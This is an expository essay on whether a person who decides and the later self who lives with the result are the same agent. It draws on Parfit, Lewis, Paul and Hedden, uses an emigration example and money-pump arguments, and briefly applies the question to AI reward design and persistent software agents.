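# Choosing for a Future Self: Whether the Self That Decides and the Self That Lives with the Result Are One Agent

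## The question and an example

People often make decisions for the person they will be years later. A thirty-year-old, for example, pays into a pension that a seventy-year-old will draw. We ordinarily assume that the saver and the pensioner are one person. But the pensioner may want different things from the saver, and some decisions cause such differences. After a career, a marriage or a move abroad, people care about things they did not care about before.

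In this report, the optimising self is the agent who makes a decision, and the optimised-for self is the later person for whose sake that agent chooses. The questions are whether the two are one agent, what would settle that, and what a rational person should do in either case.

Decision theorists mostly assume an answer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent is an entity, usually an individual person, that can deliberate and act, and the main theories concern a single choice at a single moment. The orthodox one, expected utility theory, equips the agent with a utility function: numbers that represent how she ranks outcomes, including risky ones. To rate an act she takes each way things might turn out, multiplies its utility by how probable she thinks it is if she does the act, and adds up the results:

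V(act) = Σ P(state, supposing the act) × U(act and state)

A rational agent picks an act with the highest V. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) applies this rule to a learner driver deciding whether to practise before a test. The learner's beliefs supply the probabilities, and the learner's values supply the utilities. The utilities have an arbitrary zero point and unit, so doubling them all and adding one gives numbers that represent the same values, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures.

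The formula has a single U, with no date attached. This isn't a problem for a learner whose test is four weeks away, but it is for Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters. His pension scheme lets him irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension payments to charity, and he would like to do so. But he knows that once he retires, he will prefer to give the money to his children. Should the formula use the U he has now or the one he will have in retirement?

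The assumption of a single agent is also open to question. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a man called Alexei who plays a video game. He is outside the game and acts on it only through the controller, so he can treat himself as an "unchanging indivisible atom". People deciding about their own lives are part of what they are acting on, and it affects them in turn.

The problem has no settled name, and work on it is scattered. Some philosophers speak of choosing for changing selves. Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote of "big decisions", and L. A. Paul writes of "transformative experiences". A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2008) covers "dynamic choice problems", in which a series of choices serves someone badly although each choice looks fine by itself. Economists tend to approach the problem through plans that people make and then abandon, and psychologists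 through how people imagine their later selves. The University of Bristol page for Pettigrew's book project describes the gap as a major shortcoming in the theory of rational choice that economists, psychologists and philosophers all use. The page describes a project meant to provide a remedy, so it may overstate the problem, but the criticism seems fair.

The problem arises in two areas of research on artificial agents. The first is the design of machines that learn. Designers commonly write a reward function, a rule that scores each step, and look for the policy with the highest expected total score. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in every situation it may meet. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that a single unchanging reward function cannot represent people whose preferences change. In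 their example, Alice asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order her a fast-food burger. Should the assistant obey the earlier Alice or the later one? The second area is the identity of the software itself. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) starts with a personal agent that moves from a laptop to a server and swaps one reasoning model for another, and discusses what must stay continuous for it to count as the same agent.

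### Ana's choice

Ana is deciding whether to emigrate. She can stay at home, go abroad and later return, or go abroad and remain there. By her present values, these lives score 6, 8 and 4. If she goes, her values will change permanently, and by her new values the same three lives score 3, 5 and 9. If she stays, her values will not change. She knows all this in advance.

| | Stay at home | Go and return | Go and remain |
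|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's present values | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Her later values if she stays | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Her later values if she goes | 3 | 5 | 9 |

There is some evidence that people's values change. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post by Pettigrew on the blog Open for Debate, cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi which suggests that emigrants' values move towards those of the society they join.

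Both sets of values rank going and returning above staying. But going and returning takes two decisions, and once abroad Ana will choose to remain, because she will then value remaining at 9 and returning at 5. If Ana takes this into account today and cannot bind her later choice, she has only two options: staying at home or remaining abroad. Her present values favour staying, by 6 to 4, while the values she would have abroad favour remaining, by 9 to 3. Staying gives her a life that both sets of values rank below going and returning, and going gives her the life she now ranks last.

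Staying isn't necessarily a mistake, even though both Anas would rather have the round trip. If she stays, nobody ever holds the values in the bottom row, and it is unclear why Ana should care that a person who will never exist would have disagreed with her. The round trip also has a drawback that is not reflected in her present score of 8. Her values change for good, so after she comes home she lives a life she scores at 5 while thinking about the one she gave up, which she scores at 9.

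Asking which choice she will be glad of doesn't help Ana either, because she would regret neither of the two lives open to her. If she stays, she will keep her present values and be glad she did not end up abroad for life. If she goes and remains there, she will be even more glad of how she chose. Pettigrew's character Cheragh, who is wondering whether to write a novel, gets no guidance from hindsight either, but in her case it is because she would regret both choices. Writing the novel would raise her literary standards above the level of the book, so she would wish she had never bothered, and if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

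The problem remains even if Ana is unsure whether her values will change. Suppose she gives the change a probability of p and expects to return if it doesn't happen. By her present values, going is then worth 4p + 8(1 − p), or 8 − 4p, which is more than the 6 for staying only if p is below one half. Expected utility theory therefore handles her doubt about whether she will change well, but the calculation used the top row of the table throughout, and nothing in the theory requires that row.

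The same reversal occurs in much smaller decisions. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, considers someone who wants five minutes on social media, would rather have none than thirty, and knows that after five minutes online he will want the thirty. Five minutes corresponds to Ana's round trip, none to staying, and thirty to remaining abroad, and his rankings before and during are exactly hers. Half an hour later, he has his old preferences back and wishes he had logged off, so it is easy to side with the self who made the plan. Pettigrew observes that people are much less keen to do this when the change is lasting and comes from something profound in a life. Ana never regains her earlier preference for returning.

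The example makes two assumptions. The first is that the scores 6, 8 and 4 record how Ana now values each life before she makes any allowance for what she will want later. Pettigrew accepts that if utilities just summarize a person's preferences between acts, Ana's present utilities already include however much she cares about her future wants, and no problem remains. But he thinks that values come first and preferences between acts follow from them, which leaves open what Ana should do with the values she doesn't yet have. The second assumption is that her present 8 and her later 9 are amounts of the same thing, measured on a common scale. Utility functions do not supply such a scale between two people or, arguably, between two selves. This section assumes one for now, though the puzzle so far has needed only the rankings within each row.

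### Why the later Ana might not return

A friend might know only that Ana left meaning to come back, and didn't. The friend could explain this in several ways, which require different theories.

Perhaps Ana wants what she always wanted and only her distance from it has changed. Moving back means some miserable months followed by years of a life she prefers. From five years away the months look trivial, but when they are about to begin they look enormous, and she puts off the flight. Economists describe this with discounting, which means giving a benefit or a burden less weight the further off it is. Waiting alone never reverses the rankings of someone who discounts by the same proportion for every year of delay, but it can reverse those of someone who discounts steeply over the first part of a delay and gently after that. This is the standard explanation of time inconsistency, which means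 ranking the same future options differently as time passes. A rough test is to ask Ana, on the day she fails to fly, whether she would like to move home in five years' time. If she says yes and means it, she is putting off the move because it is close, not because she has stopped wanting it.

The Ana in the table says no. She has undergone preference change, which is a change in what someone fundamentally wants rather than in their information or their distance from a reward. If she had stayed abroad because her old employer closed down, she would have been acting on new information, with the same wants as before. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws similar distinctions, separating changes that come with the mere passage of time, changes over the life span and changes that people's own actions cause. Real cases can be hard to classify. Pettigrew remarks that a twenty-year-old who prefers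 rollercoasters and a ninety-year-old who prefers steam trains may both want physical pleasure and differ only in what their bodies get it from. Perhaps every emigrant only ever wanted to feel at home somewhere. Pettigrew doubts that this explanation works for choices such as adopting a child, because it is hard to name what the person wanted all along. In Ana's case, we stipulate that her fundamental wants have changed.

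Changed wants also differ from weakness of will, in which someone acts against her own better judgement. Ana abroad acts on her best judgement. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, draws this distinction and another, between later preferences that a person has reason to distrust and those that she doesn't. His Ulysses is an office worker who wants to go home to dinner but knows that he will feel differently when his friends call to him from the bar. He suspects that his judgement will be poor at the bar door, so he has reason to settle the matter beforehand. Verbeek's Mark is eleven, finds girls repellent and can see from the older boys that this will change. It would be silly of him to commit himself now to a life without girls, because what is good for him will really have changed. The table doesn't show whether Ana's new values are more like Ulysses's wish to join his friends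 or Mark's later interest in girls, and people's intuitions about her probably depend on which case they have in mind.

The remaining explanation is that the Ana who made the plan and the Ana who declined to carry it out may not be the same agent, in which case nobody broke her own plan. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who described a person's history as "a succession of separate selves, which may have incompatible preferences", and argues by analogy that disagreeing with one's future self is no more irrational than disagreeing with a neighbour. Each Ana has a complete and consistent ranking, so neither is irrational by the usual economic standard. But the analogy works only as far as selves are like neighbours, which is the point in dispute. The later Ana has the same body and passport as the earlier one, and most of her memories.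 Philosophers ask whether such links are enough to make someone the same person, and Derek Parfit thought that the links that matter come in degrees.

It is also a question about an agent boundary, which is whatever settles which states, choices and times belong to one agent and which belong to its surroundings or to another agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) treats having a boundary as a condition of being an agent. People usually picture the boundary in space, at the skin or the edge of a machine. In Ana's case, the boundary in time is the harder one to place.

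### Five questions for any model

Anyone who offers a theory or formal model of Ana's decision has to answer five questions, though in many models some of the answers are only implicit.

1. Who chooses?
2. Who carries the choice out?
3. Who lives with the result?
4. Whose preferences score it?
5. What decides whether these are one agent?

When someone takes an umbrella on a walk, the answer to the first four questions is the same person with the same wants, and the fifth does not arise. For Ana, the answers differ. Ana today chooses whether to go, Ana abroad would have to carry out the return, and whichever Ana exists in ten years lives with the result. In Alice's case, even the chooser is separate, because her machine assistant decides whether to place the order.

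The last two questions are easy to confuse. Carroll and colleagues never suggest that Alice has become a different person, yet they cannot say which of her preferences the assistant should serve. Conversely, someone could conclude that Ana abroad is a different agent and still think that her values should count most, just as parents may give the most weight to the wants of a child who will have to live with their decision. Deciding whether the two Anas are one agent may therefore not settle whether she should get on the plane.

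## What makes a later person the same person

When Ana visits home after ten years abroad, an old friend may say that she has become a different person. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, the remark is about her character, and someone can lose the traits that define her and still exist. A separate question is whether the woman who left and the woman who visits are numerically identical, meaning that they are one thing and not two.

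On the bodily account, a later person is Ana if she is the same living organism. This fits every actual case in which we take someone to have survived or died, and it makes the saver and the pensioner one person however much the pensioner's wants have changed. It fits less well with a thought experiment in which surgeons move Ana's cerebrum, the part of the brain largely responsible for her mental life, into another body. The recipient wakes up with Ana's memories and plans. Most people judge that the recipient is Ana, but on the bodily account Ana is the organism left behind without a cerebrum. If she knew about the operation beforehand and cared only about herself, she would presumably leave her savings to the recipient. Eric Olson, who defends the bodily account, can accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005), he suggests that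 the concerns that usually accompany identity may depend on psychology.

On the psychological account, a later person is Ana if she inherits Ana's mental life in the right way, so the recipient is Ana. In the seventeenth century, John Locke tied this to memory. Later philosophers added intentions, beliefs, desires and character.

Both accounts explain identity by ordinary facts about bodies and minds. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) uses the name Complex View for the idea that identity involves nothing more than such facts. On the rival Simple View, identity is a further fact, separate from any physical or psychological continuity. Parfit compares people to nations. Someone who knows everything about the people, territory and institutions of Saxon and Tudor England has nothing left to discover about whether they were one nation, and on the Complex View the same is true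 of persons. He thinks most of us believe the Simple View. Even when we imagine a future person only partly connected to us, we insist that this person must be either us or someone else.

In that paper, Parfit asks what follows if the Complex View is true, but he doesn't defend it. One reason to accept it is that nobody could keep track of a further fact about identity. If what made Ana herself were a soul with no mental features of its own, it could be replaced every year without anyone noticing, including her. It is hard to see why she should save for whoever has her present soul at seventy.

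### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit (1973) starts from direct psychological relations, such as the one between an experience and the memory of it, or between an intention and the later act that carries it out. Psychological connectedness means that such relations hold between a person at two times, and it comes in degrees because there can be more or fewer of them. Psychological continuity means that a chain of these relations holds. Someone who remembers nothing of a particular day ten years ago has no memory connection to it, but she still has continuity of memory if, on every day since, she could remember something of the day before.

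Numbers make the difference easier to see, though nobody could really count these things. Suppose Ana at thirty has ten memories, plans and convictions, and every twenty years she loses three and gains three new ones. Two Anas are strongly connected if they share at least six. Ana at fifty has seven of the original ten. Ana at seventy shares seven with Ana at fifty, but if the three she lost all came from the original set, she shares only four with Ana at thirty. Ana at fifty is then strongly connected to both the younger and the older Ana, but those two are not strongly connected to each other.

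Strong connectedness isn't identity, because it can fade over a series of steps and identity can't. If Ana at thirty is Ana at fifty, and Ana at fifty is Ana at seventy, then Ana at thirty is Ana at seventy. Thomas Reid made this point against Locke in 1785 with the example of a general who remembers capturing an enemy standard as a young officer. The officer remembered stealing apples as a boy, but the general has forgotten it.

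Continuity avoids the contradiction because the links from thirty to fifty and from fifty to seventy form a chain. Modern versions of the psychological account therefore define identity by overlapping chains of strong connectedness. But people at the two ends of a long enough chain may have almost nothing in common. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's classification, Ana at thirty and Ana at seventy are one human being and one person but two "selves", because a self in this sense lasts only as long as strong connectedness does. Someone choosing for the future has to decide which of these to choose for, and can't settle that with a definition of identity.

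### One person with two successors

In ordinary life, identity and psychological continuity always come together, so it is hard to tell which of them people care about. Parfit's division case separates them. A patient has two brothers whose brains no longer work, and either half of his brain could sustain his whole mental life. (This exaggerates what half a brain can do, but surgeons do sometimes remove one hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, and the patients survive.) A surgeon puts one half into each brother's head. Two people, usually called Lefty and Righty, wake up, each with the patient's memories, character and plans.

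The patient can't be both Lefty and Righty, because then they would be one person, and there are plainly two. Neither is a better candidate than the other. The remaining answer is that the patient is neither and has ceased to exist. But if the surgeon had thrown away one half of the brain, the patient would have survived as the recipient of the other half. Whether he is Lefty therefore depends on what happened to Righty, and he could secure his own survival by paying the surgeon to destroy half his brain, though nobody would think that worth the money.

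Parfit concludes that the patient's relation to each successor contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though that relation isn't identity. He therefore holds that what matters is Relation R, the combination of connectedness and continuity, rather than identity. If he is right, a selfish patient who expects to divide should keep paying into his pension, and ideally pay in twice as much, because it will have to support two people.

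David Lewis agreed with Parfit about the importance of Relation R but argued that it always coincides with identity. He held that a person is a sum of stages, or time-slices, which are short-lived physical things that walk, talk and think. Stages belong to the same person when Relation R joins them. On this theory, Lefty and Righty were already two persons before the operation, but they shared their stages, and therefore one body, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork.

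Parfit replied with a version in which Lefty dies soon after the operation and Righty lives for decades. Lefty had wanted to survive, so how does it help him that somebody else did? In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, Lewis (1983) answers that the stage they shared before the operation did the thinking for both, so it couldn't want one thing for Lefty and another for Righty. The closest it could come to an ordinary wish for survival was a plural wish, either that at least one of them survive or that both do. Righty clearly gets what matters to him even though they don't both survive, so Lewis thinks the wish must have been that at least one would. Lefty had that wish too, and Righty's survival fulfilled it.

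This answer is consistent, but it brings Lewis close to what Parfit set out to show. Lewis counts Lefty and Righty as different people, so if Lefty should be content with Righty's survival, he should be content with the survival of another person. Lewis also took connectedness to be necessary for identity. He therefore accepted, as described in *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001), that a body that lived long enough to lose its psychological connections to its earlier life would then belong to a different person.

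### The self from within

The account so far describes Ana from outside, using links that a biographer could check. Paul (2016), in *The Subjectively Enduring Self*, contrasts this outside view with how a person experiences the self from within. She compares the two views to a video game in which the player sees through a character's eyes while a small map in the corner shows the same character from above. People tend to imagine the next half-minute through their own eyes and the distant future as if watching someone on the map.

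Paul uses the term "window" for the usually short stretch of time that a person naturally imagines through her own eyes. During that time, she experiences herself as one unchanging self. As time passes, the window moves and small changes add up until she can no longer see things as she once did. So being the same self from within isn't transitive either.

Paul argues that before some experiences, people can't imagine what it will be like to be the person the experience makes them. Her examples include having a first child and an operation that would give sight to an adult who has been blind from birth. Emigration may sometimes be like this. Ana could then know a good deal about the woman abroad, including her job, her friends and that she scores her life at 9, and still not understand what makes that life worth 9 to her.

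The woman abroad may still be Ana. Paul herself allows that, objectively speaking, a person can persist through changes they couldn't have imagined from within. Ana's difficulty is that she can't choose in the usual way, by picturing herself in each life and seeing which she prefers.

### From less connected to less concerned

If Relation R is what matters and part of it comes in degrees, it may be rational for Ana to care less about a later self who is less connected to her. Parfit is arguing against Henry Sidgwick's view that a rational person is equally concerned about all parts of her future.

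1. A person's identity over time consists only in psychological continuity and connectedness, together with the bodily continuity that supports them.
2. Connectedness comes in degrees, and it is generally weaker over longer periods.
3. If a relation matters, it is not irrational to give it less weight where it is weaker.
4. So it is not irrational for someone to care less about the parts of her future to which she is less closely connected.

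Parfit grants, for the sake of argument, that distance in time is no reason to care less, so a discount for weak connections differs from the discounting that made Ana put off her flight home. It would be almost the same after five minutes as after five days, and perhaps even after five years, but it would be larger after fifty years.

Defenders of equal concern can object that all the parts of Ana's future are equally hers. Parfit agrees but thinks that, without a further fact, this truth is too trivial to justify equal concern. He compares it to the fact that, given evolution, the birds outside his window are literally his relatives, in the same sense as his cousins are. Nobody concludes that he should leave the birds an equal share of his money, since a will can reasonably depend on how closely each relative is related to him.

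Anyone who accepts the first two premises but rejects the conclusion must deny premise 3 and hold that it is always irrational to consider an important relation less important because it has weakened. This is very hard to believe, since it seems reasonable to consider a friendship less important because it has weakened, so premise 3 seems true.

Parfit's argument is defensible because it claims only that weaker connections to a future self permit less concern, not that they require it. He allows that there may be thresholds above which a person can ignore differences of degree, and that actual lives may always contain enough connectedness to make equal concern reasonable. Many parents care as much as ever about a grown child who has come to share none of their beliefs, and nobody calls them irrational. The argument therefore defends a thirty-year-old who saves very little against the charge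 of irrationality, but gives one who saves a lot no reason to stop. Parfit still thinks the one who saves very little is open to criticism. He suggests that we may have to call great imprudence immoral, because it puts a large burden on someone, even if that person is oneself, for the sake of a small benefit now.

The philosopher Jennifer Whiting argues that concern for one's own future helps to create psychological continuity, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of her essay collection *First, Second, and Other Selves*. Her model is friendship. Caring specially about someone is part of what makes that person a friend, and in the same way, caring specially about one's later self is part of what joins the two selves together. A saver who cares about the pensioner she will become makes plans that the pensioner will remember and complete, so the two are more connected than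 they would be if she didn't care.

Whiting's point doesn't refute premise 3, but it does mean that people can't use the conclusion to excuse neglecting a later self if that neglect is what weakened the connection. The point applies to some kinds of connection more than others. Shared plans continue only if the person cares about the later self, whereas Ana's memories of school and her quick temper will probably last whether or not she cares about her old age.

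The reviewer also doubts Whiting's idea that we should love friends and later selves for their good character, since it does not explain why we shouldn't replace a friend with a more virtuous stranger. The reviewer would base special concern on shared history instead. If that is right, Ana has a reason to care about the woman abroad even if she finds that woman's values unattractive.

### Probabilities for who someone will be

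Ana could assign a probability that her values will change. Whether she could also assign a probability that the later woman will be her depends on what kind of doubt she has.

Williams (2013), in *Decision making under indeterminacy*, describes Alpha, who cares only about himself and is about to enter a machine. Someone called Omega will come out. There is a 50 per cent chance that Alpha passes through unharmed and is Omega. Otherwise the machine destroys Alpha and builds a new person, who is Omega. Alpha can invest a small sum that will make Omega rich, or spend it on a last party.

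| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Have the party | 10 | −90 | −40 |

Alpha should invest. He gains 90 if Omega is him and loses 10 if not, so he should invest whenever the probability of his survival is above one in ten.

Williams then considers a machine that changes Alpha so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega is him. There is no hidden answer for Alpha to be uncertain about, so he has no probability with which to combine the two columns. Williams favours having Alpha settle the matter arbitrarily, sometimes investing and sometimes not. His argument rests partly on the assumption that identity is what matters in survival. Parfit rejects that assumption, so he could tell Alpha to forget about identity and ask how closely connected to Omega he will be.

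*An analysis of decision-making under uncertainty about personal identity* (2026) proposes using probabilities on a far larger scale. It is a weak source, since its author calls it speculative and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against writing that relies on AI. The essay contrasts "closed" identity, on which each person is a separate subject of experience, with "open" identity, on which a single subject is present in everyone. The author argues that experience can't rule out either, so a purely self-interested agent has to treat other people's suffering as possibly her own and include it in her expected utility.

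For this to work, there must be a fact about which view is correct. But the author accepts that identity is nothing over and above facts about bodies and minds, so it is unclear what is left to be uncertain about. Self-interest must also follow identity, but the author endorses Parfit's claim that identity is not what fundamentally matters.

Finally, the argument works only if open identity has a non-negligible probability, and the author never gives a figure. If the probability were one in a thousand and everyone's welfare counted equally, the interests of eight billion other people would together outweigh one's own by about eight million to one. The calculation doesn't produce the milder result the author expects, which rules out extreme exploitation but leaves room for ordinary self-interest.

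Ana could know every link between herself and the woman abroad and still wonder whether to call them the same person, which makes her doubt different from Alpha's in the 50 per cent machine.

### The same person and the same agent

In decision theory, an agent deliberates and acts. It seems that an earlier and a later person are one agent only if the earlier one's decisions reach the later one in some form, such as intentions she can carry out or reconsider. Having the same body doesn't guarantee this.

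The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman in the earliest stages of Alzheimer's disease who values her creativity and independence. She signs a directive that doctors should not save her life once she has dementia. Years later she catches pneumonia. She is content by then, and when the doctors ask, she says she wants to live.

On the bodily account, she is the same person throughout. If she were also the same agent, her answer to the doctors would be a change of mind, like that of a vegetarian who once swore never to give up meat. But the vegetarian can remember the oath, see why it appealed to him and reject it. The woman with dementia may be unable to do any of this with the directive. Her earlier reasoning no longer plays a part in her decisions, even as something to reject. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many patients with dementia can still value things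 and so have a kind of autonomy. If that is true of this woman, the doctors have instructions from two different agents, even though their patient is the same person who wrote the directive.

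## Whether a rational agent is a moment or a whole life

Few people lose touch with their earlier reasoning as completely as the woman with dementia did. But some philosophers think that even in an ordinary life, a person's rationality should be judged one moment at a time. When they judge whether Ana is being rational, they treat her relation to the woman she will be in ten years as no more special than her relation to a stranger.

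The debate goes back to Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). An egoist asks why he should give up some of his own happiness for the greater happiness of someone else. Sidgwick thought the egoist might as well ask why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one later, since he doesn't feel his future pleasures now any more than he feels other people's.

Parfit turned this into an argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose Ana has a hundred euros. If she spends the money tonight, she gets 10 units of enjoyment. If she saves it, Ana at seventy gets 20, and if she gives it away, a stranger gets 30. Suppose also that tonight she cares only about tonight. She should then do something different under each of three theories.

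| | Do reasons depend on who one is? | Do they depend on when one is choosing? | Advice to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-aim theory | Yes | Yes | Spend |
| Self-interest theory | Yes | No | Save |
| Impartial theory | No | No | Give |

According to present-aim theory, a person should do whatever best fulfils the aims she has now. These aims can concern her future, so if she now wants a comfortable old age, she should save for it. According to self-interest theory, she should do what is best for her over her whole life, regardless of what she wants now.

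Parfit argues that self-interest theory faces objections from two sides. When the impartialist asks why a benefit should count for more because it is Ana's, the self-interest theorist answers that reasons can depend on who one is. The present-aim theorist can then ask why they can't also depend on when one is choosing. If the self-interest theorist insists that a reason must hold at all times if it holds at any, the impartialist will ask why it needn't also hold for all people.

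The natural reply is that Ana gets something back if she saves and nothing back if she gives. This assumes that the agent who goes without tonight is the lifelong Ana. Someone who thinks the agent is only Ana as she is tonight will say that this agent gets nothing back either way. Parfit's argument therefore shows that self-interest theory depends on a view about how long an agent lasts, though it doesn't refute the theory.

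In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel tried to show that reasons don't depend on the time of choosing. According to Piper's *Nagel's Internalism*, he holds that a judgement about what one has reason to do now implies a tenseless judgement. Suppose Ana is moving in June and will then have a reason to speak the local language. The tenseless judgement is that there is a reason for her to speak it in June. That is as true in January as in June, so she can act on it in January by booking lessons, even if she has no wish to learn yet. Someone who recognised only the reasons she had at the moment of acting would have no reason to prepare for anything, or to regret later that she hadn't.

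Piper objects that Ana's later interests needn't be her present interests, even if she is the same person throughout, because people can change their minds about matters of central importance. Nagel's argument works well for the language lessons, since Ana wants to get by abroad both in January and in June. It works much less well for the values she will acquire only if she goes.

A present-aim theorist can also state her theory without tense: at any time *t*, Ana has most reason to do what best fulfils the aims she has at *t*. Nagel's requirement therefore doesn't rule out her theory. Relying on the requirement is also risky for a self-interest theorist, because Nagel used a parallel argument about the word "I" to show that we have reasons to help other people.

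### Hedden's case for the time-slice

Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, gives a fuller defence of the momentary view. He compares Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new, with a conference where physicists defend at least a dozen interpretations of it. Most people would call Frank irrational but see nothing wrong with the conference, apparently because Frank is one person and the physicists are many. Hedden thinks the difference is in their evidence. The physicists have presumably seen and read different things, whereas Frank at breakfast and Frank at lunch have the same evidence and so should hold the same view.

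His argument about belief can be set out in steps.

1. In puzzle cases about identity, once we know what evidence each person has, we know what each of them should believe.
2. So what someone should believe doesn't depend on which earlier or later person she is identical to.
3. Being rational means thinking and acting sensibly given one's perspective on the world.
4. One's perspective consists of one's present mental state.
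5. So a person's past affects what she should believe now only through its effects on her present mind.
6. So, for purposes of rational evaluation, her relation to her own earlier and later selves isn't importantly different from her relation to other people.

The puzzle case is a version of Parfit's division. A machine in New York scans a traveller, vaporizes her and builds one exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. If the woman in Los Angeles then reads a newspaper, it is hard to deny that we can work out what she should believe about the news without knowing whether she is the traveller.

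Hedden doubts that Parfit's Relation R, which both duplicates bear to the traveller, could replace identity. The relation comes in degrees, and he finds it hard to see how a rule for updating beliefs could allow for that. He also asks why Relation R should matter to belief at all, since it isn't evidence about the news.

Hedden's view does not imply that a time-slice should be selfish. Ana as she is today may care a great deal about her old age. He denies only that rationality itself requires her attitudes to fit those she has at other times.

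### The rules he rejects

The view conflicts with two well-known principles. Conditionalization says how a person should revise her credences, which are her degrees of belief, when she learns something:

P_new(H) = P_old(H given E)

If Ana thinks she has a 75 per cent chance of getting a visa with an employer's sponsorship, and then learns only that an employer will sponsor her, her credence that she will get the visa should become 75 per cent.

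Hedden objects that Conditionalization applies only if the old and new credences belong to one person, so we can't apply it to the woman in Los Angeles until we have settled who she is. The rule also goes wrong when people lose evidence. Suppose a coin toss sends a traveller to Shangri-La by the mountains. Had it sent him by the sea, the guardians would have replaced his memory with a false one of the mountains as he arrived. On the road he is rightly certain that he is in the mountains. Once inside, he should be only 50 per cent confident that he came that way, because he would have the same memory in either case. But he has learned nothing new, so Conditionalization keeps him certain. Ordinary forgetting causes the same problem. Someone who was certain that she ate cereal one morning shouldn't still be certain years later, when she no longer remembers what she ate, but the rule keeps her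 certain too.

The second principle, Reflection, tells people to defer to the beliefs they expect to have:

P_now(H, given that P_later(H) = n) = n

This is often good advice. If Ana knows that her test results, whatever they are, will leave her optimistic about her health, she should be optimistic before she opens the envelope. But someone going out drinking who knows he will later overestimate how safely he can drive shouldn't adopt that belief now. Defenders can add exceptions for later selves who are irrational or have lost evidence. Hedden replies that the revised rule is too narrow, because the reason to defer to a later self is that she knows more and reasons well, and the same can be true of a weather forecaster.

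He puts two rules in their place, and neither mentions identity over time. Expert Deference tells a person to adopt the credences of anyone she believes to be rational and to have strictly more evidence than she has. Synchronic Conditionalization tells her to start from the one rational set of initial probabilities, P, and apply it to all the evidence E that she has at the time:

P_now(H) = P(H given E)

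If her evidence only grows, this gives the same results as the old rule, so a rational person's beliefs will normally be stable even though no rule requires it. It also explains what is wrong with Frank, whose evidence supports the same view all day.

The explanation relies on Uniqueness, the claim that any body of evidence makes exactly one set of credences rational. Many philosophers reject this claim, and Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, doubts that Uniqueness would be enough. If Frank's evidence consists of what he believes, it changes every time he changes his mind. If it consists only of what he perceives at this moment, it is too limited to support a theory of physics. Lenman (2017), in *Reasons without Humans*, objects that following Synchronic Conditionalization basically means having the credences one ought to have. He adds that nobody will ever meet one of Hedden's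 experts, because they must be perfectly rational.

Preferences are an even harder problem for the time-slice view. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a student who wants to be a doctor one day, a journalist the next and then a biologist, and who will never finish a degree at this rate. Her wishes are consistent on each day, so the reviewer can't see how she could count as irrational on this view, but also wonders whether she lacks decisiveness rather than rationality. According to Lenman, Hedden's book *Reasons Without Persons* compares stable intentions to a good memory, which is good to have but isn't a requirement of rationality.

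The book also extends Uniqueness to preferences. As Lenman reports it, the book holds that there is exactly one rational way to rank complete possible worlds, because some are better than others and an ideally rational agent would know which. If so, two Anas who rank the same worlds differently can't both be ideally rational, and her problem is to find out which ranking is correct. Lenman doubts that there are interesting truths about value that don't depend on what human beings and their societies are like. Without such truths, both Anas may be perfectly rational, as the table of her values suggests.

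### Money pumps

The best-known argument for requirements that link different times is that people who break them are open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the person making them but together lose money for certain. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* explains that philosophers use such cases to argue that a supposed requirement must be genuine if people who violate it would end up paying for what they could have kept for free, even though they knew what was coming.

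In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) describes someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple. She has one of each. Paying ten cents each time, she swaps the cherry pie for a second blueberry, then a blueberry for a second apple, then an apple for a cherry. She now has the pies she started with and thirty cents less.

A subtler pump works on anyone who violates Conditionalization. Suppose Ana thinks it 50 per cent likely that an employer will sponsor her, and 75 per cent likely that she will get a visa if one does. But if she learns that she has a sponsor, her credence in getting the visa will be only 65 per cent. A bookmaker offers her two bets now and a third if a sponsor appears, with the numbers taken from Hedden's paper.

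| | Sponsor and visa | Sponsor but no visa | No sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (now) | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
| Bet 2 (now) | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Bet 3 (later) | −$35 | +$65 | no bet |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

The first two bets are exactly fair by her present credences. The third is exactly fair by her later credence, since 0.65 × (−35) + 0.35 × 65 = 0. If the bookmaker adds one cent to each of his two offers, she will accept both and lose almost five dollars whatever happens.

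Changing values can have the same effect. Hedden adapts Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist at twenty and knows he will be a fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at sixty. At twenty he can commit $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at sixty he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. The two gifts would cancel each other out, so at both ages he would rather make neither than both. But at each age he also prefers to make the gift he can make then, whatever he does at the other age, so he makes both.

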